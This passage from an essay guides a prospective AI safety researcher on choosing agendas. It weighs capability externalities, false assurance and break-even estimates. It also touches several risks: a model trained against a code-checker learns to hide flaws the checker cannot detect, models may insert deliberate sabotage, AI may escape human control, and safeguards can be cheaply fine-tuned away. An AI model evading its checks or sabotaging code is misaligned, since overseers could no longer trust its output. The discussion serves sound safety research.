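She might hope to ignore all this and follow her career interests, since scientists compete for credit and credit is harder to win in a crowded field. Kitcher found that this can work surprisingly well. Suppose that a success on either agenda wins a prize for one of its researchers, chosen at random. With all ten on A, each has about a 4.5% chance of the prize, but one who moved to B alone would have a 6% chance. Researchers keep moving until eight are on A and two are on B. The chance of at least one success is then 47.9%, close to the best possible. If all ten had selflessly chosen the most promising agenda, it would have been only 44.6%.

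Scientific credit usually goes to whoever makes a discovery first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains this custom as a way of allocating people among research programmes. He argues that giving nothing to someone who makes the same discovery a week later is efficient where a second success brings society little extra benefit. He was less optimistic in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), which considers how the rule may fail to draw scientists to the right work.

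One such failure is that nobody gets much credit for checking published results. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that Kitcher's and Strevens's favourable view of the rule assumes that published findings can be replicated, and that the rule itself discourages scientists from trying to replicate them. If a dozen projects rely on a result about language model behaviour that nobody has replicated, trying to replicate it may be the most useful thing a newcomer can do.

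Another reason to doubt that ambition will spread people well in AI safety is that the prize in Kitcher's model depends on solving the problem. A safety researcher can earn a good salary without solving anything if a company can sell what she makes, which is true of the code-checker but probably not of a proof that some popular method is hopeless. Funding can also push people into the same areas. One experienced researcher, commenting on the essay by Gleave and colleagues, complained that large funders' calls for proposals tend to cover a few favoured areas, and that having to fit the funders' direction somewhat defeats the purpose of leading research. So the gaps in this field may well persist, and someone who wants to fill one should first find out who would pay for the work.

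### Losing an option too early

A field can start with its researchers well divided among agendas and still abandon a good one too soon. In papers from 2007 and 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer simulations to argue that scientists who share results widely are more prone to this mistake. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain his model with an example about doctors. An old drug works half the time. A new one is either slightly better or slightly worse, and nobody knows which. Each doctor prescribes the drug she currently thinks is better, learns how her patients and her contacts' patients did, and updates her opinion by Bayes' rule.

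In Zollman's simulations the new drug was better, with a success rate of 50.1%, but it sometimes had a run of bad luck. If all the doctors were in touch with one another, they all heard about the bad results and might all go back to the old drug. Nobody was then prescribing the new one, so no new evidence could correct the mistake. If each doctor sat in a ring and heard only from two neighbours, it was likely that a few missed the bad results and kept prescribing the new drug, and their results could later win the others back. Doctors in a ring took longer to agree but were right more often. In the 2010 paper, Zollman let the doctors consider any success rate for a drug and found the same thing.

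Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with other numbers and found that the ring's advantage mostly disappeared. With ten doctors who each treat 1,000 patients a round, it shrank to less than two percentage points if the new drug worked 51% of the time, and to nothing at 52.5%. The ring also improved accuracy very little in larger groups. At Zollman's original 50.1%, a hundred doctors in a ring always settled on the better drug, and a hundred who were all in touch with each other did so 99.12% of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group. The effect is substantial only if there are few researchers, they collect little data at a time, and the options are almost equally good.

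Parts of AI safety may meet those conditions, since an agenda can have only a handful of researchers and may produce only a few ambiguous results a year. Still, hiding some of the evidence would be an odd response to a shortage of it, and Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better remedies. Researchers can be a little stubborn, keep testing an option that looks worse, or agree in advance how much data they need before dropping anything. Each of these keeps people working on the unpopular option while everyone still sees all the results.

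The best-known historical example has not held up well. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant kind poorly. According to the usual story, his study led researchers to abandon the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, and doctors spent thirty years treating acid until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found the bacterium responsible. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) reviews the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's article and concludes that researchers had already largely given up on bacteria. Earlier experimenters had blamed the wrong microbes, and other scientists couldn't replicate their results. Meanwhile, treatments that reduced acid seemed to work. If that is right, the case is not evidence against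 sharing results.

It does illustrate the harm in leaving an agenda with no one working on it. In 1940, two small studies with the right stain might have saved decades, whatever other researchers were doing. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many devices for improving group decisions work by keeping a variety of solutions alive for a while. The variety should be temporary, so someone who takes up a neglected agenda should decide at the start what result would persuade her to drop it. Otherwise she may still be defending an idea that really was bad after everyone else has abandoned it.

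### What to ask the senior researcher

Following the senior researcher's beliefs can therefore mean working on a different agenda from his. Suppose he accepts the numbers in the example. He thinks A is the best agenda and is one of the nine people working on it. A newcomer who copies him becomes the tenth, although by his own estimates she would add more than twice as much on B. The largest item in his portfolio shows where he thinks much of the work should go, but not where the next person should go.

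So she should ask him, "Given who is already working on what, where would you put one more person like me?" rather than which agenda is most important. He may have an interest in the answer because he is short of staff, so it might help to ask where he would send an equally good applicant he couldn't hire. She should put the same question to someone outside his group. She also needs to know how many people work on each agenda, because only two of the five who endorse A may be working on it.

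If he names a gap, she should ask why it is there. Perhaps three people tried it, got nowhere and never published, in which case it is less promising than it looks from outside. Or perhaps it is merely dull, or hard to fund, or needs mathematics that most people in the field lack. Those are much better reasons for a gap to exist, at least for someone who can put up with them.

She could fill a gap without giving up his supervision. He probably has a side project that he thinks is worthwhile but has no time for, and data from Xing and colleagues suggest that a mentor's secondary subject can be a good place to start. If the only choice is between his main project with good training and a neglected one with none, a beginner should usually take the training.

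### Work that AI systems may soon do

Counting the people on an agenda no longer captures all the labour going into it, because AI systems now do some of the research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is self-reported by a company that sells Claude, and Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. It also covers AI research in general, so it doesn't show how much of any safety agenda a model can do. But even if the true share is half as large, a newcomer has to consider that AI systems may soon be doing the work she is learning to do.

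In the example, suppose AI systems add as much labour to A as eleven more people would, so that the nine people there become the equivalent of twenty. The newcomer would then add about 0.1 points on A, but still 3 points on B if the same systems are useless there. So the case for avoiding crowded agendas also applies to agendas that AI systems will crowd. These are likely to be the ones where a program can score each attempt automatically and a model can try thousands of times.

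This complicates the advice to choose research with fast feedback, because much of that research is also easy to automate. But beginners can't skip such research and go straight to choosing agendas. Gleave and colleagues argue that people learn to judge research ideas by carrying out many projects, and that being just an "ideas person" rarely works in a technical field. They estimate that becoming a research lead takes around five years. That is too long for someone who expects AI to transform the world within five years, whereas someone who expects ten would have about five left to use the skill. They also allow that the field may already have enough agendas, and that the most valuable work may be to implement and scale up the existing ones. If AI systems take over much of the implementation, that possibility becomes a weaker reason to train for implementation work.

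A project can still be worth doing even if an AI system could do it in two years. She would produce the result two years sooner, and sometimes that is most of its value. For example, people who are about to hand research over to AI systems need a way to catch the systems' errors before the handover, and a code-checker that arrives afterwards may be too late. There is no such benefit to finishing early if nobody needs the result until 2035.

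She can ask the senior researcher what would be left for her to do if a model wrote all the code by next summer. If he says somebody would still have to decide which errors matter, plant some that the checker has never seen, and work out whether its successes mean anything, the project will teach her skills she will probably still need. If he can't think of anything, she would do better on his side project.

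## Estimating benefit and harm before starting

So far, we have counted every success on an agenda as a gain. The newcomer will want to check this assumption before she spends two years on the code-checker. She can list the ways the project might do harm, guess how large each harm would be, and see whether the expected benefit outweighs them.

### How safety work can do harm

The harm people mention most often is a *capability externality*, a side effect of safety work that makes AI systems more powerful or brings powerful systems sooner. The results themselves can cause it. Suppose a researcher publishes a way of training models to find errors, and a company's engineers use it to train a model that programs better. That model then speeds up their work on the next one. Even a warning might have this effect. Remmelt Ellen argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*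 that when researchers at a company study what dangerous things a model could do, colleagues who hear about it may be inspired to build those abilities.

The people a project trains can advance AI capabilities, just as its results can. A fellowship might teach someone to train large models, and three years later she might be working on making them more capable. In *Which Future?*, Michael Nielsen (2026) recalls writing a book about neural networks that Greg Brockman and Chris Olah credit with helping to draw them into the field. Brockman later co-founded OpenAI, and Olah co-founded Anthropic. The book wasn't safety work, but a good course on safety methods could easily draw people into the field in the same way.

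Safety work can also speed up AI development by raising revenue. A model that behaves well attracts customers, and the developer can spend their payments on computers for the next model. Warnings about AI can speed it up too, because someone who hears that AI will be powerful enough to be dangerous may decide to build it first, as Altman's emails to Musk in 2015 show.

*False assurance* occurs when partial progress on safety leads people to believe that systems are safer than they are. Suppose the code-checker finds 95% of the errors that her team planted in a test. A manager takes this to mean that it finds 95% of all errors, and has people review only one program in ten instead of every one. Now customers encounter some errors that reviewers used to catch, of a kind the team never thought to plant. This can happen without anyone lying, but Ellen also describes a less innocent version, in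 which companies use a serious-looking safety effort to recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell products.

Safety work can also affect policy and public opinion. Karnofsky, quoted in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, says that even technical research will shape policy by affecting how tractable the problem looks. A legislator may decide that the law needn't require human review if the code-checker works well, or that only a ban will do if it fails in public. According to the list, concentrating AI in a few hands raises the risk of authoritarian rule, but spreading it raises the risk of misuse, and campaigners can turn people against their own cause. For most technical projects, the newcomer will have no idea whether the effect on policy is good or bad, so she can reasonably leave it out of her estimate. She should include it if the project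 is meant to influence a law or if she knows which officials will read the result.

### Attempts to measure side effects

Researchers can measure some of the benefit and harm of their work. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes that anyone who claims to have made AI safer first measure how much their method improves the relevant safety score, then how much it changes scores for general ability, such as accuracy on standard tasks. The method clearly helps if the safety score rises and the general ability scores hardly change. If both rise, its effect on safety is uncertain, because a more capable system may avoid some accidents but also do more damage.

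Suppose, with invented numbers, that one design for the code-checker raises the share of planted errors it finds from 60% to 80% and leaves the model's programming score at 50%. Another design finds 85% but raises the programming score to 58%. Someone who looks only at safety scores will choose the second design. Hendrycks and Mazeika would prefer the first, since the rest of the industry is already working hard on the programming score. They gave similar advice about truthfulness. A model can become more truthful by knowing more, by judging better how sure it should be, or by being more honest about what it believes. Everybody is already working on knowledge, so a safety researcher should choose one of the other two.

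In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether the field's safety tests were measuring anything besides capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, which was the weighted combination of its scores on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test scores. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to be less safe. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

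| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
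| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |

A company could therefore raise its scores on the first five by training a bigger model, and then announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They single out QuALITY and GPQA because researchers use them to study how people can supervise systems that know more than they do, which is the senior researcher's subject. Ren and colleagues conclude that much of the work in that area repackages ordinary capability research.

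That conclusion goes further than their data. They measured how many questions each model answers correctly, but a supervision experiment can use the same questions to measure how often a layperson reaches the right answer with a model's help. A correlation across models also doesn't show how a particular method affects a particular model. For example, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models, yet they accept that it may work well for comparing two calibration methods on the same model. And improving a model's score on a test with a low correlation may still have commercial side effects, since a company might well sell more of a model that flatters its users less.

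All the models in the study date from mid-2024 or earlier, so anyone relying on these correlations now should compute them again. *A brief list* reports that people now apply the worry once raised about RLHF to interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and to tests of what models can do. Neither the two steps nor the correlations would settle whether that worry is justified, because they measure only a method's effect on the model and leave out its effects on customers, recruitment, publicity, and company leaders' later decisions.

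### Wei Dai's argument about legible problems

Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) discusses those leaders. Dai had long said he wanted more philosophers to work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. He says the argument came to him when he tried to work out why it bothered him that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to do that work. His reasoning has four premises.

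1. Some safety problems are *legible*. Company leaders and policymakers can see them, and are unlikely to deploy a powerful system, or allow others to, while they look unsolved. One example from the discussion is a model that helps with terrorism on request.
2. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, and so brings deployment forward.
3. Other problems are *illegible*. Leaders don't notice or understand them, and will probably deploy without a solution.
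4. If deployment comes sooner, there is less time to solve the illegible problems.

He concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value, much like work on making AI more powerful. He thinks illegible problems are a better choice, and that making one legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for the solution.

The newcomer's estimate depends on how likely leaders are to wait until a problem is solved, as the first premise assumes. If they will wait, somebody will solve it before deployment whether or not she helps, so she can only change the date. If they won't, her solution makes the system safer and doesn't speed anything up.

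Suppose, with invented numbers, that her solution would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points if leaders were going to deploy regardless, but raise it by 0.16 points if they were waiting for the solution, because they would then deploy earlier. With a 10% chance that they are waiting, the work lowers the risk by 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.16, or about 0.43 points. With a 90% chance, it raises the risk by about 0.1 points. The work breaks even when the chance that they are waiting is about 75%. If the solution would bring deployment forward enough to raise the risk by a full point, the break-even chance falls to 33%.

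We can use the same numbers to see why Wei Dai thinks that work can turn from good to harmful. Suppose she starts on a problem that leaders have never heard of, and after two years they understand it and refuse to deploy without a solution. She has achieved something important, but by his argument she should now stop if other illegible problems remain. He warns that people and institutions will tend to carry on from momentum. One commenter replied that problems become legible gradually, and that working on a solution often makes a half-understood problem clear. That seems right, so there may be no obvious time to stop.

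Many readers asked for examples, and five days later Wei Dai gave some in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. One is that people who gain enormous power through AI may be corrupted by it. Another is that human morality may be partly a by-product of competition for status, in which case an AI that carried it out faithfully could do frightening things. A third is that AI advisers may be bad at philosophy and so give poor advice about such questions. A critic replied that a problem may stay illegible because nobody can tell a plausible story in which it leads to catastrophe, and that the longer this goes on, the less likely the problem is to be important. Others thought such questions could wait until people had an AI they could reliably correct.

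The critics' doubts affect the fourth premise. Extra time helps with these problems only if somebody spends it working on them, and very few people work on most of the items on Wei Dai's list. An extra month before deployment may do little for a problem that has three part-time researchers.

### Objections from the discussion

The first premise received the most criticism. One commenter called it "the halt assumption" and noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself MechaHitler. Carlsmith's job would include work on Anthropic's model spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. Another commenter argued that Anthropic wouldn't delay a model over a mediocre spec, so without Carlsmith the spec would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

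When another reader pointed out that companies often release products with known faults, Wei Dai replied that his argument still works if "legible" is replaced by "likely to hold up deployment". But then a researcher can't decide which problems to avoid by asking whether they are legible. She has to find out which ones companies will wait for. The evidence against the premise is also weak, because it concerns systems that couldn't do much damage. Leaders who tolerate an offensive chatbot might still hold back a system that could help kill a million people, and companies do sometimes delay a release for safety reasons. A newcomer could put the chance that they would wait for a given solution anywhere from 20% to 70%, and her estimate would be hard to refute. On the first set of numbers above, the work is worth doing anywhere in that range.

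John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, more generally distrusts arguments against making a clear improvement on the grounds that other people will respond to it badly. He said the standard reply is "good things are good", though he didn't fully endorse that reply. Wei Dai answered that people who build more powerful AI could say the same, since a powerful system also does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. Wentworth thought the cases differed because capability research directly produces the dangerous thing.

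Wei Dai is right that the slogan can't settle the matter, but Wentworth's suspicion is still a good reason to treat the estimates of benefit and harm differently. The newcomer can test whether her code-checker finds errors, but she can only guess whether its success will lead a particular board of strangers to approve a particular model three weeks sooner. She should probably give that possibility less weight than a vivid story about it would suggest.

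The remaining objection is that solving legible problems may be a step towards solving the others. Wei Dai attributes this view to Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF and defended it partly on these grounds. Wei Dai answers that the newcomer should examine how strong the dependence is, and ask whether even less legible problems would be safer to work on. The objection is too easy to make, since almost any project could be a step towards something. She should have to name the later problem and say what she would be able to do about it that she can't do now. Her project might pass this test. Ordinary bugs are very legible, because customers complain about them, and flaws that a model hides on purpose are less so. But a team that can't find ordinary bugs has little hope of finding hidden flaws.

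Another commenter added that problems usually become legible because somebody can demonstrate them in an experiment, and that they also become easier to solve then. The best time to work on a danger may be shortly before it is real, when everyone can see it. Wei Dai's comparison doesn't rule this out, because it holds tractability fixed.

He also allows exceptions for people at AI companies. He says their alignment work will almost by definition be on legible problems, but some may be able to explain why theirs is not, or may be helping colleagues see a problem they had missed.

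### Progress that makes hidden problems worse

Wentworth said he didn't worry much about Wei Dai's mechanism. He had noticed that the ways people make progress on legible problems often make the illegible ones worse, and his main example was RLHF.

He didn't explain how this happens, but it could plausibly happen with the code-checker. Suppose that, for every thousand programs, a code-writing model produces 40 flaws that the checker can detect and 10 that it can't. The company trains the model to write programs that the checker approves, which leaves 5 detectable flaws and 15 hidden ones. The total has fallen from 50 to 20, but the number of flaws that will get past the checker has risen by half, because the training penalised only those it could detect. RLHF can likewise increase the faults that raters don't notice.

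This worry would remain even if every company's leaders had good intentions and waited longer to deploy. It is also easier to investigate than Wei Dai's. The newcomer's team can count the hidden flaws before and after training, either by planting flaws of a kind the checker has never seen or by paying expert programmers to go through a sample by hand. If the number goes up, the team can keep the checker for inspection and not use it as a training signal.

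### Nielsen's case against alignment as a goal

Wei Dai and Wentworth both worry about the problems that remain unsolved, but Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that alignment work can be harmful even if it succeeds. He thinks the main danger of superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at almost everything) is the power it would give to whoever used it, and that whether it escapes human control is secondary. For example, a deep understanding of biology helps people cure diseases but also helps them design new ones. If cheap ways of causing mass death exist, superintelligence will find them sooner, and somebody will use them.

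An aligned system would refuse to help. Nielsen thinks this protects us only briefly, because people can remove the safeguards. He cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which found that retraining a freely available language model to be far more helpful in producing pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars. Armed forces will also want versions without the safeguards. In the 2026 essay he compares aligning AI to making matches safe. Societies deal with fire by changing what is around the match, with building codes, materials and alarms. Such protection is slow, unprofitable and expensive. In 2014 the United States was spending over $300 billion a year on it.

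Meanwhile, alignment makes AI easier to sell. Nielsen's example is again RLHF, which made ChatGPT polite enough for users, governments and the press, and so helped to start a race funded by enormous sums. He calls such work "market-supplied safety", since companies would pay for it anyway. In 2026 he added that this work creates demand for more of it. Alignment researchers make the systems more acceptable, so more people adopt them and the companies hire more alignment researchers, who learn to think that loss of control is the central danger. He believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similar more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

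Nielsen makes a strong case that alignment isn't enough, but he doesn't show that alignment work does harm on balance, because he never estimates how much sooner it brings dangerous systems or compares this with the risk it removes. A system that escaped control might kill a great many people using only the robots, power grids and weapons that already exist, and preventing that is valuable even if many other dangers remain. He grants that control may be helpful and even desirable. His argument is most convincing about work that companies would fund without encouragement from people who worry about catastrophe, because such work has the clearest commercial benefit and an extra volunteer adds least to it.

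He suggests that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more central and powerful, or builds capacity elsewhere in society. The code-checker fails this test if one company keeps it to improve its own product, but does much better if the team gives it to the volunteers who maintain the free software that hospitals and banks rely on.

### A break-even test

All these arguments involve a trade between a reduction in risk and a loss of time. A calculation with entirely invented numbers shows how large each would have to be.

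Suppose that one more year of preparation before powerful AI arrives would lower the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and that the code-checking project would bring powerful AI forward by three days. Losing those three days would raise the risk by 2 × 3/365, or about 0.016 percentage points, which is roughly a one in six thousand chance of catastrophe. The project is worth doing if it lowers the risk by more than that in some other way.

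To estimate the benefit, the newcomer guesses that the project has a 10% chance of giving people a reliable way to catch dangerous flaws in AI-written code, and that success would lower the risk by 0.2 points. The expected benefit is therefore 0.02 points, so the project narrowly passes. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Benefit | Cost | Net effect |
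|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0.016 | +0.004 |
| Powerful AI comes one day sooner | 0.020 | 0.005 | +0.015 |
| Powerful AI comes thirty days sooner | 0.020 | 0.164 | −0.144 |
| A year of preparation is worth 0.5 points | 0.020 | 0.004 | +0.016 |
| A year of preparation is worth 10 points | 0.020 | 0.082 | −0.062 |
| The project has a 5% chance of success | 0.010 | 0.016 | −0.006 |
| It also has a 5% chance of causing false assurance that adds 0.3 points of risk | 0.020 | 0.031 | −0.011 |

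With the other numbers unchanged, the estimated net effect becomes negative if the speed-up exceeds about 3.7 days, if a year of preparation is worth more than about 2.4 points, or if the chance of success is below about 8%. Few people know any of these numbers that precisely. False assurance deserves as much attention as the speed-up, since even a small chance of it nearly doubles the expected harm.

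The number of days is the hardest to guess, so it helps to build it from smaller guesses. If the checker made the leading company's whole development effort 1% faster for 300 days, it would bring the next systems forward by three days. The effect would be smaller if the company's progress were limited by a shortage of chips. If a rival was going to sell a similar checker after 100 days anyway, the project would account for only the first 100 days of the speed-up, which comes to one day. The rival's checker might also reduce the project's benefit, though perhaps by less, because a company that wants a product will copy the part that finds bugs but may leave out the part that looks for deliberate sabotage.

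Some days may also be worth more than others. If everything happens three days earlier, the world loses three days of ordinary preparation. If the project instead shortens the final period, when researchers can experiment on systems that are almost dangerous, the lost days may be worth several times the average. At three times the average, the harm is about 0.049 points.

Some people would dispute that an extra year helps. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in an article that Ellen quotes, gives reasons why moving faster might sometimes be safer. During a delay, less cautious developers could catch up with the leaders, and computing power could build up, making later progress more sudden. Ellen replies that every company in the race can make the first argument about the others. If 80,000 Hours' reasons outweighed the value of preparation, the speed-up would count in the project's favour,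 and only false assurance and worsened hidden problems would count against it.

Being more pessimistic about AI doesn't by itself change the answer. Someone who thinks the danger is twice as great may double both the value of a year of preparation and the value of a working code-checker, and the two doublings cancel. This suggests doing the calculation in person-years instead. Suppose all the value of preparation comes from the roughly 1,100 full-time researchers and policy staff whom *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted. Three lost days of their work come to about nine person-years. A dozen people working for a year on a project of average usefulness contribute twelve, so the project does slightly more good than harm, whatever a year of preparation is worth. But governments, hospitals and programmers are also preparing, and they lose the three days too. If their preparation adds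 a third to the total value, the project only breaks even.

The newcomer can often improve the net effect more by changing the project than by refining her guesses. Suppose the team published its collection of planted flaws, so that anyone could test a checker, but withheld the training method that also makes models better programmers. If this cut the speed-up from three days to one and reduced the benefit by a quarter, the net effect would rise from 0.004 points to about 0.010. She could propose this change to the senior researcher before accepting the job.

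## Acting when benefit and harm are nearly balanced

The code-checker passed the break-even test by 0.004 percentage points, and it failed when we changed some of the guesses slightly. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, thinks safety work in general is about this finely balanced. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, the host Rob Wiblin asked him whether someone on a well-defined project could be 60% confident of doing good, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky said he tends to think it's "worse than 51/49", meaning that the chance of doing good is only just above half.

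Karnofsky was counting effects on the whole future, over billions of years. A promising safety technique might draw people away from another that would have worked. A technique that keeps AI systems under control might help the wrong people seize power, and he worries about takeovers by people as well as by AI. A good researcher might also do harm by annoying someone important. Wiblin thought that over 20 to 50 years, the odds that the best technical work does more good than harm were closer to 60 to 40. Karnofsky said he would probably agree that such odds are more reasonable for a smaller scope, but that most people who go into AI hope to affect the larger one.

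### What a small edge is worth

Suppose a project has a 52% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 48% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected effect is 52 − 48, or +4. Moving two percentage points of probability from good to harm would bring it to zero, and moving four would make it −4. At the original probabilities, raising the possible harm from 100 units to 110 would also make it negative.

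When the possible good and harm are equally large, the expected effect is 2p − 1 times that size, where p is the chance of doing good. A project with a 60% chance of doing good has an expected benefit of 20% of the good it might do, and one with a 52% chance only 4%. Doubt about whether AI work helps or harms therefore also weakens the case for choosing it over other causes, since the 52% project is worth no more than a project elsewhere that is certain to do 4% as much good as the AI project might. Karnofsky still thinks AI is probably the most important thing to work on, though not by orders of magnitude. He wouldn't tell someone with an incredible opportunity in farm animal welfare to drop it for mediocre AI work they disliked.

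Probably no one can tell 52% from 50% here. If 52% of similar projects had turned out well, the newcomer would need a record of about 2,500 of them for that result to be two standard errors above 50%. The field has nothing close to such a record, and people still disagree about whether RLHF, its best-known project, has done more good than harm.

### Cluelessness

*Cluelessness* means having no adequate grounds for saying whether an act's total consequences are good or bad. The philosopher James Lenman raised the problem in 2000, partly by pointing out that our actions affect who will be born. If the newcomer delays a colleague by a minute, she may change which children are conceived decades from now, and one of them may start a war. In 2016 Hilary Greaves distinguished cases like this from a more troubling kind. The newcomer has no more reason to think the delay will cause a war than prevent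 one, so the unknown effects cancel out. In the more troubling cases, there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. The code-checker is one of these cases, because the newcomer has some reason to expect it to make supervision safer and some reason to expect it to bring dangerous systems sooner.

Andreas Mogensen argued in 2021 that even simple charity raises this difficulty. He compared the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. Nets save lives, but they may also increase the population, which could speed up economic growth or exhaust resources. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with invented numbers. Saving a child is worth 10 and granting a wish is worth 1. The future is worth −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't.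 The chance that they run out is 30% if the donor pays for the wish, but anywhere from 30% to 80% if she pays for nets. The expected value is then 6 for the wish and between −60 and 15 for the nets. The nets are the better choice if the chance of running out with them is below 36%, but she has no evidence about whether it is.

Kollin and colleagues model the newcomer's state of mind as a set of probabilities, all compatible with her evidence. One option counts as better than another only if it does at least as well on every probability in the set and better on some. If her evidence allows any chance from 45% to 60% that her project does good, its expected effect is anywhere from −10 to +20. The project is neither better nor worse than doing nothing, but the two aren't equally good either. If they were, adding a bonus of 1 unit to one of them would make it the better option, and here it doesn't.

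DiGiovanni (2025) adds, in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, that we can't even conceive of many of the futures that matter. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives the argument in three steps. First, to prefer one act to another for its total effect on everyone, we need grounds to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give that act the higher expected value. Second, we have no such grounds if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse. Third, our understanding is too coarse for every pair of acts, partly because people who think about the far future keep discovering considerations that reverse their earlier conclusions.

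DiGiovanni argues that discovering an effect we hadn't thought of should change what we expect of the others, and that the direction of that change is ambiguous. So he doesn't think we can assume that the unknown effects cancel, as they do when she delays her colleague. Others object that we also act on incomplete models in everyday life, and presumably we aren't clueless there. He replies that in everyday life we understand the mechanisms better, and our guesses have a record of success. We lack both that understanding and that record when we try to improve the whole future.

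DiGiovanni's argument is hard to fault on the scale of billions of years. It is less convincing for someone who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe in her own lifetime, because she can at least identify the mechanisms by which her work might help or harm. He also grants that cluelessness about total consequences doesn't undermine other values, such as honesty and compassion.

### Setting aside what one cannot assess

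Most people think that the donor should buy the nets anyway. Kollin and colleagues try to justify this with *bracketing*, which means basing a decision on the effects one isn't clueless about. In the simpler version, she sets aside everyone for whom she can't say which option is better, and adds up the effects on the rest. If she can't say which donation is better for future generations, that leaves a life against a wish. (Their range has to extend a little below 30% for this to work, since otherwise the nets are never better for future generations.)

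This version can rank one option above another even when the other would do better however the world turns out, so Kollin and colleagues prefer a version that looks for the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous essay, defends the simpler version. Both versions can produce circular rankings, such as A above B, B above C, and C above A. DiGiovanni has also objected that it seems arbitrary which effects we group together as ones we can weigh.

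Bracketing may also lead the newcomer away from AI safety. Kollin and colleagues think it favours work with near-term benefits, and a commenter on *Bracketing cluelessness*, a forum post about the theory, expects AI risk work would struggle to beat the best work on animal welfare. The newcomer could still count the hospital patients who would be safer next year because the checker found a bug, but the senior researcher gave her a different reason for joining.

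### Acting on the small edge

Karnofsky would still go ahead. He says the odds may be 51 to 49, but they concern what may be the most important event in human history. He also expects the field as a whole to do better than any one person in it, because independent errors tend to average out. If 1,001 projects of equal size each have a 51% chance of doing good, and their outcomes are independent, the chance that they do good overall is about 74%. With 10,001 projects, it is about 98%. But if they all rest on the same mistaken belief, for example that human control of AI leads to a better future, adding more projects doesn't reduce the risk.

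A project's small edge may be only an error in the estimate. Suppose the newcomer considers ten projects that each have exactly a 50% chance of doing good, and her estimates are typically off by two percentage points. The one that looks best will seem, on average, to have about a 53% chance. Her errors may also favour projects that help build AI. AI companies and their admirers have money, status and an exciting technical puzzle on their side, and people repeat pleasant arguments more readily than unpleasant ones, so she may hear an overly favourable case for such projects even if nobody lies. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* also suggests that overconfidence in the field produces a bias towards action.

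Some philosophers have tried to justify acting without a precise estimate. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports on a competition for replies to DiGiovanni that drew 76 essays. The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that we can rule out acts that aren't best on any plausible set of odds, and choose one that is uniquely best on some. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, replied that this is weak support for an act. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one set of odds but terrible on another, under which it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause.

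Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed measuring how strongly the evidence favours an act, for instance by dividing the gap between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The newcomer's range of −10 to +20 has a midpoint of 5 and a half-width of 15, so joining scores one third against an option worth exactly zero. If the lowest reasonable probability is 40% instead of 45%, the score falls to zero. Clifton objected that the edges of such ranges are hopelessly fuzzy. The judges, who included Mogensen and DiGiovanni, said the essays had not significantly changed their minds.

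### Preferring work that survives many assumptions

The newcomer can look for work whose value depends less on the odds instead of trying to refine them. Suppose a project to control AI systems does 120 units of good if the main danger is AI escaping control, and 60 units of harm if the main danger is people using AI to seize power. A second project does 25 units of good either way. The first project has the higher expected value only if she thinks the probability that escape is the main danger is above 47%, and below 33% it does more harm than good in expectation. If she isn't fairly sure which danger is greater, the second project is safer and gives up little expected value.

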